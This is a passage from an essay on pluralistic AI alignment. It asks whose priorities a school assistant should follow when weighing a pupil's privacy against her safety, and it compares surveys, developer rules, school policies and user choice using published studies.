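None of the comparisons by Jin, Shen, Jeripity Venkata, Dickerson, Wightman and their colleagues requires people and models to choose between privacy and safety. The 47 questions from the European survey include some about personal safety, government protection and independence, but none about privacy. In *ValueCompass*, seven people named privacy as a priority for AI in their comments, and 27 named fairness. The closest case is one of the ten dilemmas about personal advice, in which someone learns that a relative is seriously harming people outside the family and wonders whether to tell the authorities. Reporting would expose the relative to protect others, but the judges scored the advice for individualism, autonomy, deference to authority and family orientation, so the results don't show how the models weighed the relative's privacy against other people's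 safety.

Researchers could use the school case as a direct test by recruiting 1,000 adults in each of several countries and giving each person ten versions of the pupil's story. The versions would vary the risk of serious harm (1, 10 or 60 per cent), how much telling her parents would reduce it, whether a counsellor had promised her confidentiality, and whether her parents were causing her distress. Respondents would choose between telling the parents, keeping the secret and saying that they couldn't decide. They would also say whether they believed the stated risks. Some would answer again two weeks later, to measure how often people change their minds.

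The models would get the same stories and options as the human participants, in the same languages. Professional translators would prepare the text, and other translators would translate it back to check the meaning. Each model would see every story in several wordings, with the options in every order, and would answer in new conversations at the temperature its users normally get. Researchers could then compare the distance between the model and each country with the distance between random halves of that country's sample. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the halves would differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average by chance.

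To compare how people and models weigh privacy against safety, they would estimate the level of risk at which people in each country, and each model, become as likely to tell the parents as to keep the secret. They would make these estimates from some of the stories and check whether the estimates predicted choices in the rest. A separate test would give the model the messages and an email tool, to check its actions as well as its judgements.

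The range of risks in the stories would matter as much as the number of people. If a model starts telling parents when the risk reaches 5 per cent, and people in a country start at 15 per cent, only the stories with a 10 per cent risk would show that they disagree.

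## Whose ranking a model should follow

If most adults in a country would tell the parents at a 10 per cent risk and a model would keep the pupil's secret, it doesn't follow that the model should change. The majority may be wrong about the danger, or may have given little thought to the pupil. Anyone who thinks the model should follow the majority anyway needs a moral premise as well as a survey result, and the most plausible premise comes from democracy.

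### The argument from democratic legitimacy

The argument goes like this:

1. A model that gives the same advice in thousands of schools has much the same effect as a public rule.
2. Informed people reasonably disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, and neither developers nor experts have the authority to settle the question for everyone else.
3. When people have to live under one rule and reasonably disagree about it, the fair way to choose it is a procedure that gives each of them an equal say.
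4. A survey of the population shows what such a procedure would choose.
5. Therefore the model should follow the ranking that most of the population supports.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, cite writers who support the second and third premises of this argument. Iason Gabriel held that the central problem is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count in a society whose members disagree. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the people who shape AI safety are too alike for their decisions to be legitimate. But the fair process Gabriel calls for doesn't have to be an opinion poll.

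The first premise is stronger for an agent that emails parents than for an adviser whom a teacher can ignore. The fourth premise is the weakest. Voters usually hear arguments from both sides, know that the result will bind them, and can reverse it later. Survey respondents spend a few minutes thinking about a stranger's child, and fear can greatly change their answers, as it did during the pandemic. A survey of adults also leaves out the pupils, whose messages are at stake.

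A harder test is a majority that accepts surveillance of a minority. Suppose that 100 of a school's 1,000 families belong to a religious minority, and someone proposes having the assistant read only their children's messages. If 78 per cent of the other families agree and every minority family objects, about 70 per cent of all families support the plan. According to the argument, the assistant should recommend it.

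Most people who like the argument would reject that conclusion, and the error is probably in the third premise. Giving everyone an equal say is fair partly because everyone has to live with the result. Here 900 families are voting on a loss of privacy that only the other 100 will suffer.

Supporters could restrict the premise to rules that respect basic rights and apply to everyone alike. This rules out the plan, but someone has to decide which rights are basic, and using a survey of the majority to decide would bring the problem back. The restriction also misses less obvious cases. If the school reads everyone's messages but the assistant misinterprets the minority's slang, the assistant might wrongly flag 20 of the 100 minority pupils and 27 of the other 900. Although the rule applies to everyone alike, a tenth of the pupils would then account for over two-fifths of the mistakes.

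Public opinion still has some weight in this argument. When a rule affects everyone similarly, wide support is a good reason to adopt it, especially if pupils and parents can then predict what the school will do.

### Following the population

The best argument for following the relevant population's ranking is that someone's priorities will shape the model's advice in any case. If the population's priorities don't, a school in one country may get advice shaped by the priorities of a company in another. The main objection is the one about minorities. It is also unclear which population is relevant, since the country, the school's parents and the pupils could all rank the values differently.

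A model could follow a divided population by using its median threshold. Researchers would ask each person for the lowest risk at which they would tell the parents, then take the middle answer. If that answer is 15 per cent, most people favour telling at any risk above 15 per cent and keeping the secret at any risk below it, so an assistant with that threshold would match the majority's choice at every level of risk.

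Another way is to reproduce the disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model can represent people who disagree. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as the population is:

P(model answers *y* to *x*) = P(a member of the population answers *y* to *x*)

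Matching the distribution of people's answers is useful for simulating a population or trying out a survey, but a single piece of advice can't do it. If 70 per cent of people would tell the parents and 30 per cent would keep the secret, either answer represents only one group. A model can approximate the 70 to 30 split only over repeated answers to the same question, and then chance would decide which three in ten pupils in identical situations had their secret kept.

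The assistant could avoid the lottery by telling in the riskiest 70 per cent of cases. Its overall rate would match the public's, but in each case it would still always tell or never tell. It could also report that 70 per cent of adults would tell, which describes the distribution accurately and leaves the staff to decide. An agent doesn't have that option when it acts, because it either sends the email or doesn't.

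Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control. They add that a model that matches a population will repeat common opinions more often than rare ones, even when the common ones are harmful. They also say that nobody knows which population a general system like ChatGPT should match.

Ali and colleagues tested whether it matters whose ratings developers use to train a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher on this quality than liberals did.

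The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on different groups' ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between copies trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same size. Copies trained on women's ratings gave answers about 3.5 points less toxic than copies trained on men's.

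These differences show that the choice of raters affects a model, but they don't show that each copy represents its group. GPT-4o-mini judged every copy by the same standard, so a group might have judged its own copy more favourably. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

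How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority's rating, and by 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that including more views makes models safer.

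Keeping every rating also gave the models more data to learn from, since each answer had about three raters. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings left only one per answer and did almost as well, at 0.229. An average takes minority ratings into account but doesn't preserve the disagreement, so the results are better evidence against discarding minority ratings than for recording them separately.

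The finding is also hard to apply to privacy and safety. The researchers could say which method worked best because nearly everyone wants less toxic answers. But people disagree about whether the school should tell the parents, and no neutral score could show which way of combining their views gave the better answer.

### Following the developer's published rules

One advantage of published rules is that people can read them before relying on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public document lets people tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake, and criticise it if it is intended. Changes to the rules also have to be explicit. In the school, pupils could find out in advance what the assistant would pass on, which they couldn't do if it decided case by case.

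One objection to following the developer's ranking is that nobody elected the developer. OpenAI's goals for the document include keeping the company's licence to operate, which is a reasonable aim for a business but gives a pupil no reason to accept the company's rules. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, describes a less visible form of power. When a company turns people's moral disagreements into principles, labels and scores, it decides which disagreements can still have an effect. For example, Claude may openly disagree or refuse a harmful request, but other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment.

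Developers can ask the public. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

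The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the rules match public opinion. As OpenAI points out, the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have predicted popular answers fairly well without them. Repeating the ranking with no rules, or with deliberately bad ones, would show how much of the agreement comes from the original rules.

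Participants in the exercise could also only advise. OpenAI adopted some of their proposed changes, postponed some and rejected others, and was less willing to change the rules with the most authority. All participants read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI admits that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. More importantly for privacy and safety, participants judged each kind of behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another.

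*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tried to find out which values lay behind the rankings. It used criteria that the same participants had rated from −10 to 10, including some they had written themselves. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after cleaning. One version of the dataset keeps them all, even where they conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria for each prompt.

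In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's averaged rankings better than they predicted any one person's, matching the averaged order in about 75 per cent of pairs.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the biases of dominant views. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to stick to economics, and others wanted it to discuss the drawbacks for women. The shorter version requires the answer to mention gender equality and drops the instruction to stick to economics.

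For the school's question, the method would keep only the more popular of "tell her parents" and "keep her secret", because the two are incompatible. Someone who read only the shorter list wouldn't know there had been a conflict.

### Letting the user or the school decide

Schools differ in ways a developer can't know about. A school may or may not have a trained counsellor on site, and it has to answer to its own parents and to the law. This is the best reason to let the organisation that deploys a model set its priorities. Sorensen and colleagues call a model steerably pluralistic if its responses faithfully reflect whatever perspective it is given. They argue that a model stuck with one set of values is of little use to people who don't share them.

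OpenAI sets a few rules that nobody else can override, mostly to prevent serious harm, and a larger number of defaults that businesses and users can change. It says that if its models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Whoever sets the priority may not be the person harmed by it. The school's staff are the users, but the pupil loses her privacy, and the school might prefer a rule that protects it from complaints. Limits on what organisations can ask for would help, but the developer usually sets them, so the objection to its authority still applies. Sorensen and colleagues concede that choosing which perspectives a model may adopt can be subjective or arbitrary.

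It can also be hard to tell whether a model is following the school's priorities. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested models on the policies of different organisations. It found that in one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. A school should therefore test its assistant on cases where the school's rule and the model's default give different answers.

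### Explaining the conflict and leaving the choice to the person

A model can also present every reasonable answer instead of choosing one. Sorensen and colleagues call this third kind of pluralism Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example on safety grounds.

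This approach suits advice to the school's staff, who know the pupil and will be responsible for what happens. The assistant could explain why some people would tell her parents, why others would wait, and what facts would strengthen each case. It would then be less likely to push hundreds of schools towards the same answer. Developers can also train models directly to respond this way, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) did with a small model.

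The main objection is false balance. If the risk is 60 per cent, listing silence as one of several reasonable options could mislead a worried teacher. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that language models struggle to do this. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, so the model can't be completely neutral. This approach respects the staff's judgement, but it doesn't give the pupil a choice unless they ask her.

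The table shows what the assistant would do under each approach, using invented rules:

| Whose priority | Staff ask about a 10 per cent risk | The assistant finds the messages itself and can send email |
|---|---|---|
| The population's median threshold is 15 per cent | Advises keeping the secret | Contacts nobody unless the risk exceeds 15 per cent |
| The developer's rule is to tell parents from 5 per cent, with staff approval | Advises telling the parents | Alerts the staff and waits for approval |
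| The school's rule is to refer every case to the nurse | Advises referring her to the nurse | Emails the nurse |
| The person decides | Explains the options and asks what else the staff know | Asks the staff, and has no answer if nobody replies |

Leaving the choice to the person therefore requires a backup rule for emergencies, taken from one of the other approaches. The approaches can also be combined in other situations. For example, a developer could forbid the targeting of minorities, the school could choose a threshold within that limit, and the assistant could tell staff when a case was close enough for reasonable people to disagree. The public could help set the limit if the people most affected by it had a say.

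### Right answers for the right reasons

Each approach assumes that the assistant can apply a priority sensibly once someone has chosen it. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that current tests don't establish this. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, they distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

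An assistant might advise telling the parents because most stories about self-harm in its training data end that way. It would agree with most people in ordinary cases, but give the same advice even when the parents were causing the pupil's distress. Haas and colleagues recommend testing for competence by changing relevant and irrelevant details in turn, using new questions that models can't have memorised. They consider competence the best evidence that a model will keep giving appropriate answers when large numbers of people use it.

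Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, similarly criticize tests that only check whether a model predicts people's verdicts. Such tests also tend to highlight the morally important facts. When the researchers hid these facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The test with hidden facts is more realistic for the school's assistant, which would have to find the important messages among thousands of ordinary ones.

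Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this pessimism has gone too far. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 per cent on those lists when they wrote ordinary answers to 100 of the dilemmas. When asked to write the lists themselves, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Models may therefore recognise considerations that they leave out of their answers.

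But much weaker models did almost as well at writing lists. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81 per cent of the points, although its ordinary answers scored only 54. Either small models also know most of the relevant considerations, or a long list of general points is enough to do well. Either way, deciding which considerations matter most in a particular case is harder. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a list and producing a well-reasoned answer are different abilities, and they leave open how performance relates to competence.

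Competence wouldn't settle whose ranking to follow. The member of staff who would tell the parents from a 5 per cent risk can respond to all the relevant reasons, and so can the colleague who would wait until 15. Haas and colleagues recognise that morality varies between cultures and suggest an international effort to develop culture-specific tests. A test that accepted only one answer at a 10 per cent risk would mark one of the two colleagues wrong, however well she had reasoned.
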